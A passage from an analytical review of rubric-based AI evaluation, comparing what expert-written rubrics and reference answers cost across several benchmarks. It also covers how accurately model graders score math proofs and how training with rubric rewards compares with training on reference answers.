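The most detailed record of expert time comes from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 patient encounters, 87 of them synthetic. The rubrics are used to grade the notes that an AI system drafts from each conversation. For each rubric, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote typically five criteria. A model then graded both notes three times. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if every score for the best note was higher than every score for the worst.

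The clinicians spent 919 hours and created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,108 passed the test and were accepted. That comes to 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The hours also cover reading the case, ranking the notes and reviewing the scores, so the writing alone took less. But the study used only 1,646 of the rubrics, two per encounter, which raises the cost to about $56 per rubric used. Shah and colleagues don't say how long a clinician would have taken to write the note instead, so their figures can't show which was cheaper.

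OpenAI's model o3 wrote a rubric for each of the same encounters for about $0.02 each. Shah and colleagues did not put these rubrics through the best-against-worst test, but they compared how the model's and clinicians' rubrics ranked ten notes per encounter. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the first four versions of the note-writing system, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (median tau 0.47 to 0.57) more than with the model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's (0.42 to 0.46) about as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43).

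Part of this change is an artifact of the later notes being better. Most scores were near the maximum, and rankings of nearly equal notes tend to disagree. But that should also have lowered the model's agreement with the clinicians, and it didn't. Model-written rubrics therefore look like a reasonable substitute for expert-written ones when ranking notes of this kind, though this doesn't show whether they are good enough to train a model on.

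*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports payments instead of hours. For its benchmark of Chinese legal questions, each expert earned $44.10 to $73.50 per question for the reference answer and the rubric together. Three experts worked on every question in separate rounds, and the total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or $177 per question. Filtering left 649 questions, which raises the cost to about $237 per remaining question. The experts wrote the reference answers first, then used them to construct the rubrics, and the payments don't show how much of the work went into each.

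For *ProfBench*, professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting wrote criteria without a reference answer. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) report that each task took one person 10 to 20 hours, which covered devising a question that calls for a report of several pages, writing 15 to 60 criteria with a justification for each, and grading three AI-written reports on every criterion. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement, and the 10 to 20 hours don't appear to include the reviewers' time.

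No published study seems to have timed the same experts writing both full answers and criteria for the same questions. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. For each of its 100 tasks, an investment banker wrote a realistic request, carried it out, compared the result with an AI agent's attempt, and then wrote the rubric. Carrying out a task took bankers 5 hours on average and 21 at most. The rubrics have 150 criteria on average, and bankers spent "thousands of hours" writing and refining them. Even 2,000 hours would mean 20 hours per rubric, four times the average time for carrying out a task.

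Bankers worked more than 5,700 hours on the benchmark, although completing each of its 100 tasks once would take only about 500. This is the best available evidence against the premise that criteria take less time to write than answers. Some of the hours went into tasks that never reached the benchmark, and others into early drafts, when committees of bankers struggled to agree and their rubrics varied haphazardly between similar tasks. Lau and colleagues eventually gave the bankers model-written draft criteria and templates in which they only had to fill in key values, so a later project might need less time.

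Dividing the reported hours by the number of criteria gives a rough way to compare these projects.

| Collection | Expert time per criterion | What the time covers | What the experts had in front of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench II | 2.5 minutes | Review | Finished expert articles |
| Clinical notes (Shah and colleagues) | 3.5 minutes | Reading, ranking, writing, checking scores | Three to five AI-written notes |
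| PaperBench, assuming 50 hours | 7 minutes | Rubric and addendum | A finished research paper |
| BankerToolBench | At least 8 minutes | Writing and refining criteria | Their own deliverable and an AI agent's |
| ProfBench | 20 to 39 minutes | Question, criteria, grading three answers | No reference answer |
| ResearchRubrics | 65 minutes | All reported labor | No reference answer reported |

The times are shortest where the experts already had something resembling an answer. The comparison is crude because a criterion can require far more in one collection than in another, and the hours cover different work. Still, the pattern suggests that experts spend most of their time working out what a good answer contains, which they have to do for both rubrics and answers. If so, writing a rubric instead of an answer saves less time than one might expect.

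### Experts often write the answer anyway

In many recent benchmarks, experts write a reference answer as well as a rubric, and use the answer to write or check the rubric. For each question in *GDP.pdf* (2026), a test of reasoning over professional documents, the rubric's author worked from an expert reference answer. Experts for *APEX-Agents* (2026) produced a model solution to every task and graded it by hand against the rubric, which has about four criteria on average. *FinProBench* (2026) requires that a grader can verify every criterion against a finished professional deliverable, and that the rubric gives this deliverable a meaningfully different score from worse ones. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), auditors spent just over 1,100 hours on tasks, reference answers and rubrics, even though an AI model extended a senior auditor's example rubrics to most tasks.

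Commercial data work can also put the answer before the criteria. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each question, and then a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. The article adds that AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write such standards.

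For all these projects, $W$ is the cost of the answer plus the cost of the rubric, so the rubric cannot be the cheaper option. Paying for both still makes sense because a finished answer shows that the criteria can all be met together.

*RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to describe images, is the only one of these works to price answers and rubrics separately, although models wrote both. Two models wrote descriptions of 50,000 images for $517, and one of them then wrote the rubrics for $111, about a fifth as much. The method needed the descriptions first, so the total cost was $628. Having a model draft the criteria doesn't remove the human work either. Six experts needed about 150 hours to correct model-drafted rubrics for *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks.

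### Human grading can cost more than the answer

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request and a finished deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a presentation or a legal document, which an expert produced and other experts grade against. In the public subset of 220 tasks, the deliverable took an expert 404 minutes on average and was worth $361 at typical wages. The experts reported these times themselves and reviewers checked them. A table in the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5 hours for the same subset, and the paper doesn't explain the difference from 404 minutes.

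Experts graded the models' deliverables by comparing them with the human one, without knowing which was which. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three experts graded each one. If every grading took as long as the first, testing one model on one task would cost $774, more than twice the price of the human deliverable. Grading all seven models in the study would cost $5,418 per task, 15 times as much as writing the reference answer.

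With numbers like these, $g$ is the quantity worth reducing. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to make the comparisons, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Rubrics are another way to take experts out of the grading. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) notes that GDPval's task writers also wrote detailed scoring rubrics, originally to guide the human comparisons. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) uses 201 of the tasks and reports the official rubric score instead of how often a model's deliverable beats or ties the expert's.

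A rubric saves little work if people have to apply it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, needed about 500 person-hours to decide whether 2,458 outputs each met a single criterion. That is about 12 minutes per decision, including time for a second independent opinion and for settling disagreements. At that rate, grading one ResearchRubrics report with 26 criteria would take about five hours, much longer than a GDPval comparison. Graders can work faster when told to, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) told lawyers to spend at most 20 minutes on either a rubric evaluation or a comparison.

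Once a model does the grading, a rubric has no clear cost advantage over a reference answer. A model can compare an answer with a reference in a single judgment, while a rubric may require dozens. Grading is becoming cheap with either method. Model grading in *DRBench Pro* (2026) cost $0.27 per report on average, and the reports in its human annotation sample had about 300 criteria each. When the grading cost $g$ is this low for both methods, the cheaper option is the one with the lower writing cost $W$, unless the rubric also makes the grading more accurate.

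### Upkeep

Rubrics and reference answers both go out of date, partly because facts change. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria they had collected because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, including some that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. A criterion that states the fact and its date avoids this problem, but somebody has to revise it when the fact changes. This is usually less work than revising a reference answer whose argument depends on the same fact.

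Rubric-based evaluations also need more work as models improve. In the clinical study, the median score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions of the system, and at least a quarter of the scores in the last three versions were perfect. The rubrics were still correct, but they left less room for scores to rise, so measuring further progress would require stricter criteria or harder cases. PaperBench could need similar work. Starace and colleagues warn that future models may have learned the papers' published code in training, and each replacement paper would need a new rubric.

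Developers who train on rubric scores may want to revise the criteria as the model's answers change during training. *RubiCap* instead writes each rubric once, in advance, and predicts that rewriting rubrics against the current model would be far more expensive.

### Where the premise holds

Criteria are most likely to take less work to write than an answer when the answer takes days and an expert can state the main requirements without producing it. Replicating a research paper is one such task, although even there the rubric took about as long to write as the PhDs' 48-hour attempts. The comparison also depends on the length of the rubric. BankerToolBench's deliverables took 5 hours, but its rubrics of 150 criteria took much longer, while the four-criterion rubrics in *APEX-Agents* were presumably quick to write.

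Criteria are usually not cheaper to write than short answers. No expert could write and weigh the seven criteria for the boric acid question faster than its one-sentence answer. Even fairly demanding answers can cost much less than a careful rubric. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that a company paid biology PhDs $100 an hour to answer questions about laboratory methods, at about two hours per question. Each answer therefore cost about $200, whereas 10 to 20 hours of the kind of work behind a *ProfBench* task would cost $1,000 to $2,000 at the same rate.

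A rubric that costs more to write than an answer can still save money when it replaces human grading many times over. In the clinical study, the clinicians' work cost about $112 per encounter. The system produced 70 notes for each encounter across its seven versions, so the rubrics cost about $1.60 per note. In training runs, a rubric can be used to grade far more answers than that. But someone who only needs to choose between two reports would do better to pay an expert to read them, which took less than two hours in GDPval.

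## Grading accuracy with a rubric, a reference answer, both or neither

When a model grades answers and each judgment costs little, the choice between a rubric and a reference answer depends mainly on which one produces more accurate grades. The most direct test is to have the same grader mark the same answers with the rubric, with the reference answer, with both and with neither. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) ran this test on mathematical proofs, for which the rubric is a marking scheme.

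### Six graders under four conditions

Ma and colleagues built ProofBench from 145 problems in six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, for a total of 435. Experts with competition experience scored the proofs from 0 to 7. Of the proofs, 41% had more than one grader, and those graders' scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

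Six models then graded the same proofs. The table shows each one's mean absolute error, which is the average distance in points between its score and the experts' score.

| Grader | Both | Marking scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
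| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

Every grader was more accurate with the marking scheme alone than with the reference solution alone, and every grader except o3 was also more accurate with the scheme alone than with both. The second result is much less certain than the first, because each figure has a margin of error of at least 0.12 points and the scheme alone beat the combination by only 0.04 points for GPT-5 and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1.

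The scheme's advantage also depends on what the scores are for. Kendall's tau, which depends only on how a grader ranks the proofs, was 0.48 for o3 with either the scheme or the reference alone. For GPT-5, it was 0.54 with the scheme and 0.50 with the reference. Only some of the weaker graders ranked proofs much better with the scheme, such as DeepSeek-R1, at 0.45 against 0.29. So for o3, the scheme mostly helped put scores on the experts' scale. Matching that scale matters for a benchmark, but much less for training with GRPO, which only compares answers to the same question.

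### Why graders without context overrate weak proofs

With neither a rubric nor a reference solution, all six graders gave too many points on average, from 0.9 too many for o3 to 2.6 for GPT-4o. The reference solution alone removed only part of this excess. With the rubric alone, o3 and GPT-5 gave slightly too few points, by 0.4 and 0.2, while the other four still gave too many.

The excess was concentrated in weak proofs. With neither document, o3 overrated proofs worth 0 to 2 points by 1.7 points on average. For proofs worth 5 to 7 points, its scores were 0.8 points lower than with both documents. One proof, for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition, relied on an inequality that fails for some values. o3 found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point when it had both documents, but called it "essentially correct" and gave it 7 when it had neither. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 largest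 disagreements of this kind and found that 80% involved sophisticated-looking proofs with a fundamental error.

Their explanation is that a grader can judge how far a proof has come only if it has a way to solve the problem. Without context, o3 overrated proofs by 1.4 points on problems it could not solve well itself. Another test, on proofs from two much smaller models, fits this explanation. About 70% of those proofs deserved zero points, and o3's error fell from 1.76 points with neither a rubric nor a reference answer to 0.49 with both.

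*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found the same generosity when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs without context. On human-graded solutions from MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent competitions, Gemini's scores were off by 2.32 points on average. Giving every proof the average score would have reduced that error to 1.87 points. Gemini was still fairly good at separating nearly complete proofs from the rest, so it struggled mainly with partial credit.

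### What the marking scheme has in common with the experts' scores

In ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, under an instruction to treat the official solution as authoritative. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. A grader with only the scheme was therefore working from a condensed solution with points attached, which the experiment shows is more useful to a grader than the full solution without points. This supports replacing the reference answer with a rubric during grading, but it doesn't show that the rubric can be written without a reference answer.

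The comparison also favors the scheme because the experts had it when they scored the proofs, along with the reference solution and an AI-generated judgment they could consult. Ma and colleagues told them to use the scheme as a guide rather than a rigid checklist, but a grader that sees it still learns how the experts were likely to divide the seven points. A grader with only the reference solution has to guess whether a key lemma is worth 2 points or 4.

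Ma and colleagues also gave o3 the reference solution with a new scheme, which Gemini had written from the same instructions as the original. The error rose from 0.96 with the original scheme to 1.16 with Gemini's new one, and to 1.20 with one that o3 wrote. The error with the reference alone was 1.33, so the new schemes kept only between a third and a half of the original scheme's improvement. The rest apparently came from using the same scheme as the experts. Kendall's tau changed little. It was 0.50 with the original scheme, 0.52 with Gemini's new one and 0.46 with o3's.

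The graders' instructions also differed between conditions. A grader with only the scheme had to follow it exactly, while a grader with both documents could treat the scheme as advice. For three graders, Ma and colleagues also tried strict instructions with both documents, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Grader | Scheme only, strict | Both, strict | Both, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
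| o4-mini | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.34 |

When the models were told to follow the grading scheme strictly, adding the reference solution made almost no difference to o3 and o4-mini and slightly increased Gemini's error. So much of the apparent harm from adding a reference to the scheme came from the looser instructions. Only o3, the most accurate grader in the study, clearly benefited from having both, and only when it was allowed to depart from the scheme.

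Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *QED-Nano*. They compared graders by how far each proof's score was from the average for its problem, which cancels out constant overrating. Adding a reference proof to a strict marking scheme raised the error for all three graders they tried, for example from 1.19 to 1.26 for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, so they left the reference out when they trained a model on the scores. The grades treated as correct came from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison measures agreement with Gemini and only indirectly with people.

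### When the grader only has to say whether a proof is correct

Marking schemes help less consistently when graders can't give partial credit. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately models judged proofs as correct or incorrect, with and without a marking scheme. It measured accuracy with F1, as in the test of PaperBench's grader.

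| Grader | MathArena, no scheme | MathArena, scheme | ProofBench, no scheme | ProofBench, scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The marking scheme made little difference on 204 proofs that came mostly from MathArena, but it helped on the proofs from ProofBench, especially for the weaker grader. This could be partly because the ProofBench experts used the same schemes. That is unlikely to explain all of it, since MathArena's problems also come with marking schemes, and the MathArena set contained fewer correct proofs.

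Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues also tested whether graders could pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 ProofBench problems. Ma and colleagues had found that o3 chose better proofs with both a reference proof and a grading scheme than with the reference alone, and did worst with neither. Using two other graders and 32 judgments per proof, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found no benefit from either, and Qwen3-235B did worse with them. A single problem out of 29 changes the score by more than three percentage points, so neither result is very stable.

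Even a strong grader with a reference solution can accept bad proofs. GPT-5 passed 7 of 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), all of which contained critical errors. Neither providing a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgments fixed this. When correct proofs are this rare, a 15% error rate can mean that every proof the grader accepts is wrong.

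The same graders did far better when the document they received gave the correct answer. Qwen3-30B judged solutions to problems with numerical answers, and half of the solutions were correct. Of the solutions it accepted, 60% were correct when it graded without the answer and 92% when it had the answer. A rubric in another field may also contain facts that determine whether a response is correct, such as the 150 mEq in the bicarbonate example. A grader can't work out such facts from the question as easily as it can check a step in a proof, so the results for proofs may understate how much a rubric or a reference answer helps in medicine or law.

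### Newer graders on altered solutions

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues compared graders that had both a rubric and a reference solution with graders that had neither. They did not test either document alone, so their results can't show which one helps. They took the reference solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025 and inserted errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points. Two annotators independently graded the resulting 48 proofs.

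Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement with the human grades. It is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for chance agreement, and it penalizes large differences much more than small ones. The table gives the average kappa over repeated attempts for six of the graders, and the average number of points by which they were too generous (+) or too harsh (−).

| Grader | Agreement, both | Agreement, neither | Points too many or few, both | Points too many or few, neither |
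|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 | −1.0 |

Of the 14 graders tested under both conditions, 10 agreed more with people when they had the documents and 4 agreed less, including the last three in the table. Human annotators agreed with each other at 0.76. Even when the researchers combined 16 attempts, no model reached 0.70, a level some educational testers accept for automated scoring. Without the documents, the best result was 0.53. The graders did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures are not an upper limit.

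Several graders in this study were too harsh without context and became too generous with it, unlike in ProofBench, where context made overly generous graders stricter. Ospanov and colleagues think the marking scheme leads smaller graders to award most of the points on each line. The design of the test proofs probably contributes too. Each is a reference solution with a few errors inserted, so a grader that compares the two will find them almost identical. A proof that a model writes from scratch rarely resembles the reference so closely, which may be why the reference was less misleading in ProofBench.

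### Valid proofs by another route

A problem can have several correct proofs while the marking scheme follows only one, a difficulty that altered reference solutions hardly test. The flexible instructions of Ma and colleagues address it by having the grader consider mathematical validity first, then the constraints of the problem, then the marking scheme and finally the reference solution. If a proof uses another valid method, the grader awards the points for the checkpoints that play the same logical role. It may not deduct points merely because a proof uses a different lemma or omits a step that its own method doesn't need. MathArena's grading instructions in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) likewise put validity first and allow other techniques, although the grader receives a marking scheme but no reference solution.

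The second problem of the 2025 USAMO shows why such instructions are necessary. It asks for a proof that a polynomial with distinct, nonzero roots has a root that is not real if every real factor of a certain lower degree has at least one zero coefficient. The reference solution assumes that all roots are real and derives a smaller polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients. It then proves that this is impossible, once with Rolle's theorem and once with Descartes' rule of signs. The marking scheme gives 5 points for everything up to this last step and 2 points for a "complete Rolle or Descartes proof" of that step. A solution with a flawed last step can score at most 5.

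Suppose a proof follows the reference to the last step and then uses Newton's inequalities instead. For a polynomial with distinct, nonzero real roots, they imply that

$$b_j^2 > b_{j-1}\,b_{j+1}$$

where $b_j$ is any coefficient between the first and the last, and $b_{j-1}$ and $b_{j+1}$ are its neighbors. Two zeros in a row would turn this into 0 > 0, which is false. The proof is complete and deserves 7 points. A grader that applies the scheme literally gives it 5, because it uses neither Rolle nor Descartes.

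Suppose a second proof differs only in quoting the weaker form of the inequality, with ≥ in place of >. Two zeros in a row then give 0 ≥ 0, which is true, so there is no contradiction and the last step fails. This proof deserves at most 5 points under the scheme, but a literal grader would give it the same score as the valid proof.

A generous grader with only the reference solution could easily give both proofs 7. Both match the reference for most of their length, and the reference doesn't mention Newton's inequalities, so it doesn't help the grader check the one symbol that matters. It also doesn't specify how many points to deduct for a failure at the end. Whichever document it has, a grader has to check the last step itself to tell the proofs apart.

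The average errors of o3 and GPT-5, the two best graders in ProofBench, are consistent with these risks. When given only the scheme and told to follow it exactly, both gave slightly too few points. When given only the reference, o3 gave 0.5 points too many and GPT-5 gave 0.8 too many.

Flexible instructions help only if the grader is good enough at mathematics to use them. They reduced o3's error but increased o4-mini's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's, as the table of strict and flexible instructions shows. Qu and colleagues also found that flexible instructions increased GPT-OSS-20B's error, from 1.21 to 1.43, on 438 human-graded solutions from MathArena. A developer with a weak grader may therefore get more accurate scores on average with strict instructions, even though they deny credit to some valid proofs. Training on those scores would also teach the model to prefer the official method.

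A better marking scheme can remove some of the conflict. An expert who reviewed the model-written schemes for Ma and colleagues noticed that these schemes usually gave partial credit for steps along the official solution. For a 2024 olympiad problem about finding a bound, the official scheme instead gave points according to how strong a bound the student had proved, so any method could earn points. The expert pointed out that a model can't anticipate other strategies unless it has examples of them.

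Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues supply those examples. They collected many correct solutions to each problem from an online forum, and their system grades a proof in five steps:

1. A model sorts the reference solutions into groups by similarity.
2. It finds the group most similar to the proof.
3. It breaks a solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides seven points among them to make a marking scheme.
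5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference, and grades the proof with the new scheme.

They report closer agreement with human grades than from a single judgment made without references. The grading scheme now fits the method used in the proof, but only if someone has already posted a similar solution. As with the Pyramid method for summaries, the rubric becomes fairer to different answers because people have written more reference answers.

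## Training a model on rubric scores instead of reference answers

Marking schemes helped the strongest proof graders more with the scale of their scores than with ranking the proofs, but GRPO depends on the ranking. A rubric that makes a grader more accurate on a benchmark might therefore do little for training. Training the same model with rubric-based and reference-based rewards would test this, and Gunjal and colleagues made that comparison in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

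### How the training works

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. They had GPT-4o write rubrics from the medical reference answers and o3-mini write rubrics from the science ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. They then used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to every question in a batch, and GPT-4o-mini used the question's rubric to give each answer a reward between 0 and 1.

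They tried two ways of combining the criteria into this reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the grader judges each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights. In *implicit aggregation*, the grader reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" and "optional" in place of numbers, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The explicit method takes about 120 judgments per question (16 × 7.5), while the implicit one takes 16.

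Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as sometimes brittle. The bicarbonate example suggests why, since the overdose outscored a safe dose under a fixed sum. But because implicit aggregation produces a single rating, a developer can no longer see which criterion lowered an answer's score.

A model trained with the same four criteria for every question (correct, complete, concise and useful) did worse than one trained with criteria specific to each question. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to general criteria missing what a particular question requires.

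### Six ways to train on the same conversations

Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, so it can be used to test expert-written criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. All three rubric methods in the table use the single rating from 1 to 10.

| Training method | Expert material it needs | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
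| Imitating expert answers | Answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | None | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | Answers | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | None | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | Criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | Answers | 35.9% |

The most relevant comparison for replacing reference answers is between training on physicians' rubrics, which scored 34.8%, and training on a reference-guided rating, which scored 31.7%. The rubrics had an advantage, though, because the test also scores answers with physicians' rubrics. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria recur with the same wording in many conversations, so the model trained on physicians' rubrics had been trained on some of the exact criteria in its test.

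This can't explain the whole lead over reference answers, since the model-written rubrics did slightly better still without using the physicians' wording. But those rubrics shared the test's checklist format, and Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that training and testing on the same benchmark amplifies the gains from rubrics. The researchers also tested models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where the rubric format gives no such advantage. Training with rubrics there gave a relative improvement of at most 7% over plain ratings, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. They describe the advantage over reference-guided rating as small but consistent.

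GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, which could have raised the scores of every method that used a grader in training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, provide some evidence that this effect is small. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* with different graders, then tested each version with GPT-4o-mini. On a 1,000-conversation subset, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 29.6%, below the models trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (31.0%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (31.7%).

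### A lead of 0.3 points

The model trained with rubrics made without a reference answer scored 32.0%, only 0.3 points more than the model trained with the reference-guided rating. Gunjal and colleagues nevertheless write that even the weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" that rating. They give no margin of error for these scores. As a rough estimate, if the scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 1,000 conversations has a standard error of 25/√1000, or about 0.8 points, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Testing both models on the same conversations should reduce this figure somewhat, while differences between training runs would add to it.

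Other results in the paper also vary by more than 0.3 points. Training on rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers gave a score of 35.9% in the main comparison and 37.2% in a later table, with the same starting model and the same test. Gunjal and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also had six models write rubrics without reference answers, and training on these gave scores from 31.1% to 34.2%, averaging 32.5%. The lowest of the six scores is below the score for reference-guided rating.

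The choice of grader can affect scores far more than the 0.3 points at issue. When Liu and colleagues changed the grader but kept the rubrics and training method fixed, scores on the English part of HealthBench ranged from 29.6% to 33.9%, a spread 14 times as large. The results therefore support the weaker claim that model-written rubrics made without a reference did about as well as rating against one.

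Those rubrics, written without help from anyone with medical expertise, still raised the score by a substantial 8.1 points over the plain rating. Little of this gain seems to come from medical knowledge in the rubrics, since the ones written by the small Qwen-7B-Instruct led to a score of 31.9%, almost the same as the 32.4% with o3-mini's. Having a list of criteria seems to have mattered more than which model wrote it, at least on a test that also uses such lists.

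Adding expert knowledge to the rubrics raised the score by a few points, whether it came from reference answers or from physicians. Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised the score from 32.4% to 35.9%, and the physicians' rubrics reached 34.8%. The highest-scoring method therefore still needed reference answers, although the 1.1-point gap is too small to show which of the two is better.

Gunjal and colleagues offer further evidence that reference answers improve rubrics. They took 3,027 clinician-approved answers, had o3 write a worse version of each, and asked graders to score both. Graders scored the approved answer higher more often when their rubrics came from reference answers. But the approved answers are probably the same ones that served as references, and an answer will naturally score higher than a damaged copy on a rubric extracted from it.

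### Why removing the fault criteria changed nothing

Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubrics to see which ones mattered. The model scored 37.2% when trained on the full rubrics and the same when trained without the fault criteria. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Removing the labels for each criterion's importance raised it to 38.8%, although a difference of 1.6 points could be chance.

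Training may still need absence criteria, even if removing some of them loses little. The instructions for the medical rubrics required each fault to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The "Does not mention" faults describe omissions, which the presence criteria often cover already. For instance, the bicarbonate rubric rewards an answer for explaining that partial correction avoids overcorrection, then deducts a point if the answer doesn't mention the risks of overcorrection, so deleting the second criterion would change little.

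The wording may also have caused grading errors. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase their fault criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting one adds to the score. But their bicarbonate example describes the fault itself, and a grader that took "Does not mention the risks" literally would reward the omission. It is unclear how many of the rubrics in this experiment had this problem.

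Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble anticipating which mistakes deserve a penalty, which often takes human expertise. HealthBench's physicians wrote such penalties, but nobody repeated the training with those penalties removed, so the experiment shows only that model-written penalties of this kind added nothing.

### Getting more out of a reference answer

Comparing rubrics with a weak reference-guided grader would make the rubrics look better than they are. Shi and colleagues found that a grader needs detailed instructions to use a reference answer well. They had 11 open models choose the better of two answers on five datasets with human preferences, using references from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The graders agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference, 74.0% and 74.8% with two existing prompts that supplied the reference but gave little guidance, and 79.1%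 with Shi and colleagues' detailed prompt.

Under the detailed prompt, the grader must check facts and numbers against the reference, study how the reference fulfills the request, and mark down material that goes beyond it. Gunjal and colleagues instead asked for a rating based on how well an answer "compares to the reference response", with a short list of factors such as accuracy and completeness. So their 31.7% might underestimate how useful a reference answer can be. But marking down extra material could lower scores on HealthBench, where more criteria concern completeness than any other quality.

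Weak graders benefited most from the references. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Similarly, in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics helped small graders most in recognizing the better of two answers.

Shi and colleagues then used references in both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learned to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. In the second, the model wrote five new answers to each instruction and compared every pair of them itself, using the reference as a guide. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers, then made the best of the five more likely relative to the worst. The table shows scores on two tests in which another model compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

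| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then grading without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then grading with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

References improved the second stage in all four comparisons, by 2.3 to 5.6 points. References from the weaker GPT-4o-mini still helped. Imitation alone also worked well here, although it did worst in the HealthBench comparison. One likely reason is that the models here imitated a much stronger model whose style suits tests graded by models, while the HealthBench model imitated answers approved by clinicians.

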